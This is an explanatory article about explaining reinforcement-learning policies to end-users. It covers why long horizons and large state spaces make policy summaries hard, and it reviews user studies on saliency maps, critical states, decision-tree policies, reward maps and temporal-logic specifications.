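# Explaining long-horizon AI policies to end-users: why summarising sequential decisions in large environments is hard

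## Policies, horizons and what a user needs to know

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, chooses an action in every situation it may meet. Explaining policies is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, shaped much of the field. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) states that many of the field's early advances concerned systems that make a single decision, such as a classifier that labels an image. An agent that acts over time poses a different problem, because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, and the reason for an action may lie many steps ahead.

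End-users are people who rely on or direct an agent without having built it. They cannot work out the agent's policy by inspecting the neural network that computes it, and they have no time to watch the agent in every situation. They can instead use a policy summary, a short account of how the agent behaves across situations.

### A robot in a warehouse

A warehouse robot, for example, collects items and brings them to a packing station. Its state is a full description of its situation at one moment, including its position, its remaining charge, the items still missing from the order and the positions of the other vehicles. The description must also include anything about the past that still affects the future. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving forward one cell, turning, lifting an item or docking at the charger. After each action, the robot enters a new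 state and receives a reward, a number its designers use to express what they want. They might set it at 10 for each delivered item, −30 if the battery dies in an aisle, and zero otherwise.

The policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action. Most of the agents discussed here use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns its policy by trying actions and adjusting towards those that bring more reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent passes through. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. Here, that is one order of two items, and it ends when the robot has delivered both or run out of power. The horizon is the number of steps over which the robot's choices and their consequences extend.

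Designers usually make later rewards count for less. If r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ for the next one and so on, the robot tries to maximise

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with little charge left. An item from the order lies to the left and the charger to the right. If the robot turns left, it delivers the item five steps later, and the battery dies ten steps from now. If it turns right, it recharges and delivers the two items after 15 and 25 steps. Leaving chance aside, and with γ = 0.9, the Q-values are:

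- left: 10 × 0.9⁵ − 30 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9 − 10.5 = −4.6
- right: 10 × 0.9¹⁵ + 10 × 0.9²⁵ ≈ 2.1 + 0.7 = 2.8

So the robot turns away from an item it was sent to fetch and earns nothing for the next fifteen actions. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the penalty for the dead battery shrinks to 0.03, while the quick delivery is worth 0.31, so the robot turns left. The warehouse, sensors and rewards are the same in both cases, but the lower γ gives later consequences less weight.

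### One decision and the whole policy

A user who asks why a robot turned right at a junction wants a local explanation, which accounts for one decision. Questions about how the robot behaves when its battery runs low, or how it works in general, call for a global explanation, which accounts for the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, places a third target between the two, a particular sequence of the agent's interactions with its environment.

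Many local explanations use feature attribution, a technique from work on classifiers that scores each input for its influence on the output. For image inputs, researchers often display the scores as an overlay called a saliency map. At the junction, the method might give high scores to the battery reading and the charger's position. Those scores could be accurate and still not help the user understand the robot's behaviour, because a defective robot that circles the charger whenever its battery is low, and never docks, could produce the same scores. Baier and colleagues point out that attribution may identify the features behind an action without clarifying how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows. Older work on automated planning addressed this by linking each action in a plan to its contribution to the plan's success.

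In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and then ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

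| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Video of the agent in a similar past situation | 53.0% |

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals; people most often took the agent that was trying to die for one that was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a viewer can identify a goal from such a map only if the same features matter to the human and the network for that goal. The forecast did better, largely because it showed negative rewards only for the agent that was trying to die, which made that goal easy to identify. Only the video clearly helped across all the goals, and people still got nearly half the answers wrong with it. Each participant answered only four questions per explanation, and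 the survey had no attention checks after the opening, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the gap between the map and the video is wide enough to hold despite these limits.

A summary of the whole policy can also be unhelpful. "It collects items and recharges when necessary" is true of the warehouse robot but would not help someone standing at the junction. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2025), the report of a 2024 seminar, says that explanations of isolated actions miss the full complexity of sequential decisions, and that summaries of entire policies are often too high-level to be helpful. Listing the full plan does not solve the problem, because a plan may have hundreds or thousands of steps.

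Designers must also choose what to explain. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues distinguish the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the agent's representation of the environment. If the robot avoids an aisle because its map wrongly marks the aisle as blocked, an explanation of its decisions will sound sensible but leave the user puzzled until someone mentions the map. They also note that execution can depart from what the agent planned for. The agent may meet events that its model did not capture, or change its plan midway, and a user may need an explanation of the change.

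### What the summary is for

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, write that people need to know an agent's behaviour in advance when they are choosing between interchangeable agents, working alongside one, or deciding how much autonomy to grant it. They add that, with this knowledge, drivers of autonomous cars could better anticipate when the car must hand over control.

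These occasions call for different information. A warehouse manager comparing two robots needs to see the situations in which they act differently, not those in which both do the same thing, such as driving down an empty aisle. A manager deciding whether to let one run unattended overnight cares more about rare situations in which a mistake is expensive. Workers who share the aisles need to predict where the robot will go next, and whoever holds the stop button needs to know beforehand which situations the policy handles badly. Researchers have addressed these needs unevenly. Of the 29 works on policy summaries that Saulières counts, only two compare one policy with another, although choosing an agent is the first use that Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne mention.

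*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) examines more closely when a user should take over from a robot. It proposes showing users the policy's critical states, those in which, according to the policy, the choice of action matters a great deal. Suppose a user has reviewed these states and accepted the robot. When a new state comes up, the user need not intervene if the choice of action seems unimportant. If the choice seems important and the summary included a similar state, the user has already approved the action and should leave the robot alone. If it seems important but the summary included nothing similar, the policy has failed to recognise a critical state, and the user should take over immediately.

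This requires people to notice when a critical state is missing, and they turned out to be only moderately good at it. Huang and colleagues gave 72 people either a hand-built set of critical states for the video game Pong or only a statement that the policy wins 95% of the time. Trust fell sharply when the set included a visibly wrong action, but not significantly when a critical state was missing. Participants who saw a set with a missing state took control only slightly more often, a difference too weak to rely on. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set still took over in a critical state much like one they had just watched the policy handle correctly. The researchers suspect that Pong's simplicity inclined people to give the policy the benefit of the doubt.

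### The 2018 proposal

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne turned these needs into a research problem they called strategy summarisation, where "strategy" means policy. Most earlier work explained a decision after the agent had made it, but they wanted to describe in advance what an agent is likely to do. Listing the agent's action in every state is impractical, because there are far more possible states than anyone could review. Users could already query a policy through existing interfaces, but this took a lot of knowledge and effort. The alternative was to demonstrate the agent's behaviour in a few well-chosen states, and Amir and colleagues divided that work into three parts.

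The first part is the representation of states. The warehouse robot may work with laser readings and wheel speeds, while its supervisor thinks in terms like "aisle 4, low battery, one item to go". Someone has to decide which raw states to treat as the same for the user. Amir and colleagues suggest asking domain experts to do this, or having many people program their own strategies for the task and then grouping the states in which those strategies tend to act alike.

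Next comes extraction, the choice of what to show. In a longer version, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, state it formally: given a simulator of the agent, choose a set of state-action pairs

T = {(s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k)}

where k is the number of examples the user has patience for. Alternatively, look for the smallest set that guarantees a certain coverage of the possible states. One criterion is importance. At the junction the two turns differ by more than seven points of expected reward, whereas in an empty aisle a small detour costs almost nothing, so the junction is worth showing; the authors' own HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selects states on this principle. But a summary made up of ten nearly identical junctions would waste its budget, so variety matters too, and so does the likelihood that the user will ever meet the state. For a comparison of two robots,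 the places where they disagree matter most. With k fixed, every rare emergency that goes in pushes out something the user will see daily.

The last part is the interface, where video suits a physical robot and text or charts may suit an agent that gives investment advice. Users should also be able to steer the summary in their own words, instead of through the system's parameters, for example by asking for the riskiest situations or describing one it left out.

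All three parts depend on an assumption about how the user will generalise from a handful of examples to an enormous number of states. Someone who sees the robot head for the charger on low battery might learn a direct rule, "low battery, go to charger". Someone else might infer the robot's priorities and conclude that avoiding a dead battery matters more than a quick delivery. The two will disagree about what the robot will do when it has little charge but is one cell from the packing station. Amir and colleagues report that, in simulations, a summary built for one of these ways of generalising often led to poor reconstructions of the policy when the learner used the other. Nobody knows in advance how a given person will generalise, so *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested human participants, who inspected summaries of 24 steps in a grid world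 or 12 in a simulator of HIV treatment and then predicted the agent's actions in states they had not seen.

### How researchers test understanding

Towers and colleagues cite a review of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. The papers with user studies mostly draw on five kinds of test.

- Predict the next action: participants see a situation and say what the agent will do, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), where they watched a ten-second clip and chose among descriptions of the next step.
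- Identify the agent: participants decide which of several agents, or which of several goals, lies behind the behaviour, as in the Ms. Pacman experiment.
- Pick the better agent: participants choose between two agents, as in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), or judge from clips how capable an agent is and whether it needs help, as in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019).
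- Answer questions: participants use the summary to work out facts about the agents' behaviour, such as how several of them coordinate their tasks.
- Rate the explanation: participants say, usually on a five-point scale, how clear, useful or convincing they found it.

A good score means different things on different tests. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that predicting the next action is easy to set up but has little explanatory value over long horizons, since an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach one goal. A participant can correctly predict the right turn at the junction for the wrong reason, such as believing that the packing station lies that way. Asking participants to predict the agent's goal avoids this problem but requires training a separate agent for each candidate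 goal. Asking for the next subgoal ("recharge, then fetch") would suit long tasks best, but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's actual subgoal. The choice of test also limits which explanations can be evaluated. For example, it makes little sense to show participants an explanation that states the next action and then ask them to predict that action.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the least trustworthy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that 20 participants answered questions about coordination better with a new kind of summary than with a flowchart-style baseline, yet their ratings showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the flowchart looked familiar. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 with the video and 3.50 with the sentence describing the next action,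 although the video led to almost twice as many correct answers. When they said they were very confident after reading that sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Gyevnar and Towers would still use ratings to record what people like, alongside tests of what an explanation enables them to do.

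## How longer horizons and larger environments multiply what must be explained

The most literal account of a policy is a table with one row per state and the agent's action beside it. Even a small warehouse makes such a table unmanageable. Suppose the robot works on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and its state consists only of its own position and which of ten items are still on the shelves. Each item is either present or absent, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and for each of them the robot can stand in any of 100 cells:

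100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 states

A grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 items has 400 × 2²⁰ states, or about 419 million. Compared with a grid of 100 cells and 10 items, the larger floor multiplies the number of states by 4, and the ten extra items multiply it by 1,024. Each additional yes-or-no fact in the state doubles the total. A battery gauge with ten levels multiplies it by ten, and a second vehicle multiplies it by roughly the number of cells it could occupy.

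A summary can show only a sample of the table. A summary of 200 states would already be long, yet it would cover at most 0.2% of the states in the small warehouse and 0.00005% of those in the large one. Each state shown would have to represent about 500 states in the small warehouse and about two million in the large one.

### When episodes stop resembling one another

A designer could show complete episodes instead of separate states. This works when episodes resemble one another, but random events make longer episodes differ more. Suppose each step goes as expected with probability 0.9, and otherwise something interferes, such as a slipping wheel or a blocked crossing. The most likely path, in which nothing interferes, then has probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 over 10 steps and 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 over 50. It is also unrepresentative, because an episode of 50 steps contains five disturbances on average.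 A user who saw only that path would not see how the robot recovers from disturbances.

*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) measures the spread of an agent's paths by their entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about where the agent will be next. If an agent moves to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1, each step adds 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Over 50 steps this adds up to about 23 bits, as much as in a choice among 11 million equally likely paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a robot no incentive to move predictably, so the paper proposes training for a low entropy rate as well. The 11 million overstates the problem for a user, though, because many of those paths differ only in whether the robot waited at one crossing or the next.

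Errors in a viewer's predictions compound in the same way. Someone who predicts each action correctly 95% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another, gets all of 50 actions right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic round and ask how long a task can be before the chance of a flawless performance drops to a given level s. If p is the accuracy per step, the answer is

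H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A user who predicts each step with 95% accuracy has an even chance (s = 0.5) of getting about 14 steps in a row right. At 99% accuracy, this rises to about 69 steps. An even chance of getting 50 steps right requires 98.6% accuracy per step. Understanding single decisions slightly better therefore makes a large difference over a long episode.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that nobody recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues derived it for language models carrying out long tasks, but their own experiments contradicted the first assumption. When models kept a running sum, their accuracy per step fell as their earlier mistakes accumulated in the context, although models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect. For human viewers, the effect of a mistake depends first on the task. A person who sees the robot's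 true position after every step can start afresh each time, and will get only two or three of the 50 predictions wrong. But if the person must forecast the whole route in advance, all the predictions after one wrong turn will be about the wrong aisle.

Errors also cluster. If a viewer misjudges the robot only when its battery is low, and one episode in ten spends half its steps in that condition, the viewer's average accuracy is still 95%, but nine episodes in ten go perfectly instead of one in twelve. All the mistakes fall in the episodes where a wrong expectation could do the most harm. A high average accuracy or a high proportion of faultless episodes can therefore hide a serious gap in the viewer's understanding.

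### Reasons that lie in states the user never sees

The robot with the low battery turned right at the junction to avoid being stranded. Someone could watch a well-trained robot make such detours for months and never see it stranded, so they would not see what the detours prevent. Showing more of the robot's behaviour would not help, because the policy avoids the part of the environment where it would be stranded.

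Baier and colleagues write that each choice in a sequence has to take account of all the future states it could lead to. If every step has two possible outcomes, ten steps can produce 1,024 different futures and fifty can produce about 10¹⁵. Even an explanation of a single decision can therefore cover only some of the possible consequences, much as a policy summary can cover only some of the states.

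Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, argue that explanations confined to the present moment, such as saliency maps, leave users to work out the future consequences themselves. They think people can do this in familiar surroundings but should not be expected to do it elsewhere. They want explanations to project the consequences forward, including the worst, the best and the likely ones. For a traveller on a network with random delays, they suggest simulating the policy many times and showing how often the simulated trips pass through each part of the network, along with the spread of trip lengths. The spread matters because the policy maximises average reward over many trips, and the traveller may make only one. The paper illustrates its position with route-finding examples and leaves open how much of such a forecast people can take in.

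Hidden information also makes a policy harder to explain. Suppose the robot cannot see round corners and has to remember which aisles it found blocked. Its choice now depends on what it has observed so far, so it can act differently in two situations that look identical to a bystander. The number of possible observation histories multiplies with every step, just as the number of possible futures does. Krajna and colleagues add that, when information is incomplete, the best policy may choose at random between actions. The explanation then has to convey the probabilities, which a user cannot work out from a single observed action.

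A long episode does not always require planning far ahead, however. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) estimates how many steps an algorithm must plan in full before it can fill in the rest of the episode with random moves. In many of the 155 deterministic environments it studied, the action that would be best if the agent behaved randomly from then on was also the best action for an expert. An explainer could justify such an action without describing the agent's later plans, since its advantage does not depend on them. This may not work for the warehouse robot, because the benefit of recharging depends on what the robot does with the charge.

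### A long table can have a short description

These counts measure the size of a table, but a large table does not always need a long explanation. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. That sentence describes the environment completely, while a full listing needs 1,024 states and more than ten million transition probabilities. A policy with a large table can also have a short description, such as "always take the same action".

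A more useful rule for the warehouse is "go to the nearest item, pick it up, repeat". Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, obtained this policy automatically. Their program generated 514 candidate features of a single 5 by 5 grid with scattered rewards and blocked cells, then searched for the simplest set of features that could separate good moves from bad ones. It kept two, which *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans* (2018) had already arrived at with the help of sample plans: the number of rewards left, R, and the distance to the nearest one, D. The policy has two rules:

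- if R > 0 and D > 0, make a move that reduces D
- if R > 0 and D = 0, pick up the reward

Francès and colleagues proved that these rules collect every reward on a grid of any size, so the rules stay the same when the number of states grows from 102,400 to 419 million. Later work supports this with larger tests. In *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025), the learned policy for this task solved all 30 large test grids. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained neural networks on grids with at most 8 rewards and tested them on grids with up to 23.

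Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, turns this intuition into a measure. The difficulty of an environment is the length of the shortest program that acts optimally in it:

difficulty = min K(π), taken over all policies π that earn the highest reward

where K(π), the Kolmogorov complexity of π, is the length of the shortest program that computes π. This can be very different from the length of the action sequence. Suppose an environment displays an unpredictable stream of symbols and rewards the agent for copying each one. A list of the agent's actions would be as long and patternless as the stream, but "copy what you see" describes the policy completely.

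Hernández-Orallo also shows that the shortest optimal policy can never be much longer than a description of the environment, because a program could simulate the environment and try every option. This guarantee is of little use to people, because a description helps an end-user only if they can apply it in the time available. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a reader who has learned them still does not know which move to make.

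### How much of the environment a policy uses

An agent may also visit only a small part of its environment. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) measured this on standard models of games and communication protocols. They expressed policies as decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the state that end in an action. The number of questions roughly measures the length of the description. Saulières counts 27 works that express policies as decision trees, more than use any other form.

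For each model, Andriushchenko and colleagues took an optimal policy and counted the states it can reach that offer more than one action. They then converted the policy into a tree with a fast tool that does not search for the smallest tree.

| Model | All states | States that need a decision | Questions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire-t-3-600 | 1.1 million | 1,147 | 12 |
| pacman-30 | 853,000 | 673 | 144 |
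| pnueli-zuck-5 | 308,000 | 2,395 | 1,258 |
| ij-20 | 1 million | 624,000 | 393,000 |

In three of the four models, less than 1% of the states need a decision. Having more of these states does not necessarily mean a longer tree, since one tree covers 1,147 states with 12 questions and another takes 144 questions to cover 673.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' results for two harder models show the same point more clearly. For a model with 1.5 million states, they reduced a tree from 236 questions to 22 by replacing its branches with smaller ones, which lowered performance by about 1%. For a model with only 23,000 states, the same procedure reduced the tree from 841 questions to 452. The first model has 65 times as many states as the second, but its final tree is about one-twentieth the size.

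Small trees can suffice for a third reason, which the table does not reflect. In many states the agent's choice makes no difference, so the tree can pick an action at random. In the model ij-20, an extreme case, a policy that takes one particular action whenever it is available, and otherwise picks at random, performs as well as the optimal policy whose tree has 393,000 questions.

### The short description may belong to another policy

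The two policies for ij-20 earn the same reward but behave differently, which creates a difficulty for anyone who has to explain an existing agent. If the agent runs the complicated policy, the simple rule correctly describes how an agent could succeed, but not how this agent acts. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same problem in some other environments, where one optimal policy fitted into a tree of depth two but the optimal policy their solver happened to compute did not fit into a tree of depth five.

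Accepting slightly worse performance can allow a much simpler policy. In a small maze where the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell, the best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree four levels deep. A tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps, because it avoids a staircase of walls in one corner and handles it poorly if the robot slips into it. Hernández-Orallo anticipated this trade-off, arguing that an environment is easier than its optimal policy alone would suggest if a far simpler policy achieves almost the maximum reward.

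Simplifying a policy slightly can make it perform much worse. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that in a three-dimensional navigation task, the best three-level decision tree scored 1.00, on a scale where 1 is optimal, and the best two-level tree scored 0.06. An explanation shortened from three levels to two to make it easier to read would therefore describe a policy that fails.

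The warehouse rule has the same weakness when used to describe a trained robot. Suppose a straight aisle has one item a single cell to the robot's left, another two cells to its right and a third six cells to its left. A robot that always goes to the nearest item goes left, then right, then left again, travelling 12 cells. A robot that goes right first and then sweeps left collects everything in 10. If training rewarded speed, the robot may well have learned the shorter route, and "it fetches the nearest item" will mislead its co-workers where the two routes differ. Francès and colleagues looked for policies that solve the task but need not be optimal, because many tasks have no short general policy that is optimal.

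A designer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the simple policy itself. The tree then describes the agent exactly, and the designer can weigh the lost performance against the gain in clarity. Language models offer another way to avoid it. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent reads an environment's source code, writes a policy as a program, and improves the program by running it. Such a policy is already text, though written for a computer. If the deployed agent is a neural network that outperforms such simple policies, its users still need an explanation of the network.

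### Policies that resist shortening

Almost all possible policies have no short description. With four possible moves in each state, the small warehouse allows 4¹⁰²⁴⁰⁰ (or 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰⁰) different policies. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so all but a tiny share of policies need far longer descriptions, and most need one nearly as long as the full table. Trained policies are not random picks, however, and it is reasonable to expect regularities in them because aisles look alike and a good move in one is usually a good move in the next. But ordinary training rewards only performance, so it doesn't guarantee that a person could name those regularities.

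A long horizon can destroy the regularity even in a tiny environment. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed an environment whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, which moves all its binary digits one place to the left. The agent earns a reward whenever the first digit is 1. One of its two actions incurs a small reward penalty and flips the digit that will become the first digit H steps later. H is 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps after which discounting makes rewards fade.

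In an environment studied by Dong and colleagues, the state is a single number, and three straight line segments are enough to draw how each action changes it. The best policy, however, switches back and forth between actions over 2^(H+1) intervals of that number, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. That is 2,048 intervals for γ = 0.9 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for γ = 0.98. Even a policy that earns 92% of the maximum return needs exponentially many intervals. Dong and colleagues also generated simple environments at random and found that a fair number had optimal Q-values much more complicated than their dynamics.

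Yet the same policy fits in one line: flip the digit in position H + 1 if it is 0. The length of the description depends on the language used. A reader who sees the state as binary digits can follow this rule at once, but it is useless to someone who sees only a needle on a dial. In algorithmic information theory, changing the language adds a fixed amount to the description's length, equal to the length of a translation program. An end-user has to learn the language, which may take longer than understanding the rest of the explanation.

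Under a standard assumption, some policies are long in any language. Liberatore proved that some compactly described environments have no compact optimal policy, even when policies can be written as arbitrary logic circuits, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems, and a collapse, which theorists consider unlikely, would mean that all the classes above some level are the same. The result concerns worst cases and does not establish how often a warehouse or a road network resembles them. Liberatore also points out that a policy's length is separate from the difficulty of finding it, since a problem that no algorithm can solve may have a one-bit answer.

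Conversely, a rule can be easy to state but impractical to follow. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes environments in which the reward is simple to compute, but working out the best action is as hard as deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be true. "Take action 1 if the formula can be true" would be a complete explanation, but it would not help anyone predict the agent.

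### Short, but in whose words?

A description can be short and easy to compute but still mean nothing to its reader. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a method for learning readable policies that order jobs in a workshop. One of its rules takes a weighted sum of five quantities, abbreviated LD, AM, AO, JD and ST, and selects a procedure called MWR if the total is positive. A specialist can see that the rule favours jobs with a lot of work remaining when many operations are available and their durations are similar. A shift supervisor would need that explanation instead of the formula. The paper includes a language model as an optional way to interpret the rules and leaves studies with people to future work.

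Krajna and colleagues discuss explanations that describe when the agent takes each action, using a list of familiar predicates such as "part detected" or "at delivery area". These explanations work on small problems, but in larger ones the list grows until the explanation stops making sense. "Fetch the nearest item" avoids this problem because "nearest" applies to any number of items. A short description of a large environment depends on finding words like this, and the search does not always succeed. For example, *Learning General Policies From Examples* lists 14 tasks for which its method found no general policy.

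Early experiments on video games showed that a policy can be made much smaller and still be hard to understand. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained networks with memory to play six Atari games. They converted each network's memory and its view of the screen into a limited set of codes, recorded which code followed which, and merged codes that played the same role. For Pong, this reduced 373 memory codes and 372 screen codes to 3 and 10, and the policy still achieved a perfect score. The Freeway policy simply pressed "up" at every step. For Boxing, 13 or 14 memory codes and 79 to 119 screen codes remained, and the method did not assign a meaning to any of them.

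Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that shrinking further sometimes merges situations that mean different things to a person, so they stopped short of the smallest version and kept the policy's main decision points separate. The conversion into codes can also lose a rarely needed behaviour. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, a rule that a person could state in a few words. The network that Koul and colleagues trained did this and scored 773, but its coded versions failed to press the button, waited until time ran out and scored between 377 and 423.

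## What experiments show about the limits of human understanding

A shorter description of a policy takes less effort to read but usually leaves something out. Researchers have measured both effects by giving people explanations and testing how well they could use them. Most of these experiments used small environments, such as a grid of 25 squares or a pole balanced on a cart, and even there people made many mistakes and sometimes gave up.

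### Detail costs effort

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, which Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah published in 2022, compared many ways of telling people what an agent is rewarded for. Explanations that grouped related features by hand struck a good balance between understanding and workload, the mental effort an explanation demands. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, then looked for a way to produce such groupings automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing a description while keeping the part that helps to predict something else. It looks for the grouping that will

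maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the thing described, such as a square on a grid. Y is what the user wants to predict, here the reward on that square. Z is the group the explanation puts the square in, such as one colour on a map. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. So I(Y;Z) measures how much the colours reveal about the reward, and I(X;Z) measures the complexity of the map. β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a higher β gives a coarser map.

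Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four cells, with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A map could colour them in several ways:

| Colouring | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One colour for all four cells | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| One colour for 1 and 0.8, another for −0.8 and −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| One colour for 1 and −0.8, another for 0.8 and −1 | 1 bit | 0.81 |
| Four colours | 2 bits | 0 |

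Distortion is the average squared error of someone who sees only the colour and makes the best possible guess at the reward. The two maps with two colours are equally complex, and since all four rewards differ, each carries exactly one bit about the reward, yet one of them is nearly useless. Sanneman and colleagues judged their maps by distortion because a count of bits does not measure how large the errors are.

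The main experiment used a grid of 5 by 5 squares with rewards between −1 and 1. In one version the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other the rewards were random. Participants saw a map with between one and eight colours. Some maps grouped squares by reward, while others grouped them by row or column, which made them equally complex but with more distortion. After each map, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard six-question workload questionnaire, and took two tests of understanding.

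One test asked them to rank a set of features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the participant's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. With three features, a participant who reverses one pair shares two comparisons out of four and scores 0.5. For the other test, participants drew the best route they could from a start square to a goal:

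score = 1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best route earns 3, the worst −3 and the participant's 1.5, the score is 0.75.

A second experiment replaced the squares with colours, and each colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained. Each experiment had 45 participants after exclusions. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together).

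| Rewards | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18, not significant |

Distortion is strongly linked to the ranking score on the grids. This link is partly built into the test, because someone who reads a misleading map correctly will still rank the features wrongly. The evidence linking complexity to workload is weaker. Complexity predicted workload on only one of the four reward patterns when each was analysed separately. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two patterns in each experiment and accounted for differences between individuals, the link was significant in both experiments.

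The route scores followed distortion less closely than the rankings did. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the extra work of turning rewards into a plan. In the colour experiment, participants also had to apply what they had learned from a colour chart to a separate grid, and some found the best route by guessing. If a policy is explained through the agent's rewards, the user must still do the planning. There are 70 shortest routes between opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid and about 35 billion on a 20 by 20 grid. People do not compare routes one by one, but they have many more ways to go wrong on the larger grid.

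A designer could use these results to set a maximum workload that users will accept, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the least distorting map at that complexity. Sanneman and colleagues note that this requires knowing the agent's true rewards, and that their exact method slows down considerably as the grid grows.

The method's measure of complexity also ignores the size of the map. Eight colours that cover roughly equal shares of a map amount to about 3 bits, whether it has 25 squares or 400. On this measure, the two maps should be equally tiring to read, but the larger one may well take more effort. An experiment with only one grid size cannot test whether it does.

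### Checking a rule against everything it allows

Instead of a map, a user may receive a set of rules that the agent's behaviour must satisfy. Signal temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas about time. A rule for the warehouse robot might require that its charge always stays above 10% and that it reaches the packing station within the next 50 steps. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

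One experiment tested 62 people using a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Each participant judged 30 cases. A case paired a starting position with a specification for blue's plans, and the participant decided whether every plan that meets the specification wins, some plans that meet it lose, or no plan can meet it.

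On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing answers at random would be right 33% of the time. But half the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading them would have averaged 50%.

Participants leaned towards approval. They accepted valid specifications more often than not, and did the same with those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Readers could make the same mistake with the warehouse rule above. They can easily picture the robot arriving at the packing station with the missing item, but the rule is also satisfied if the robot arrives with nothing.

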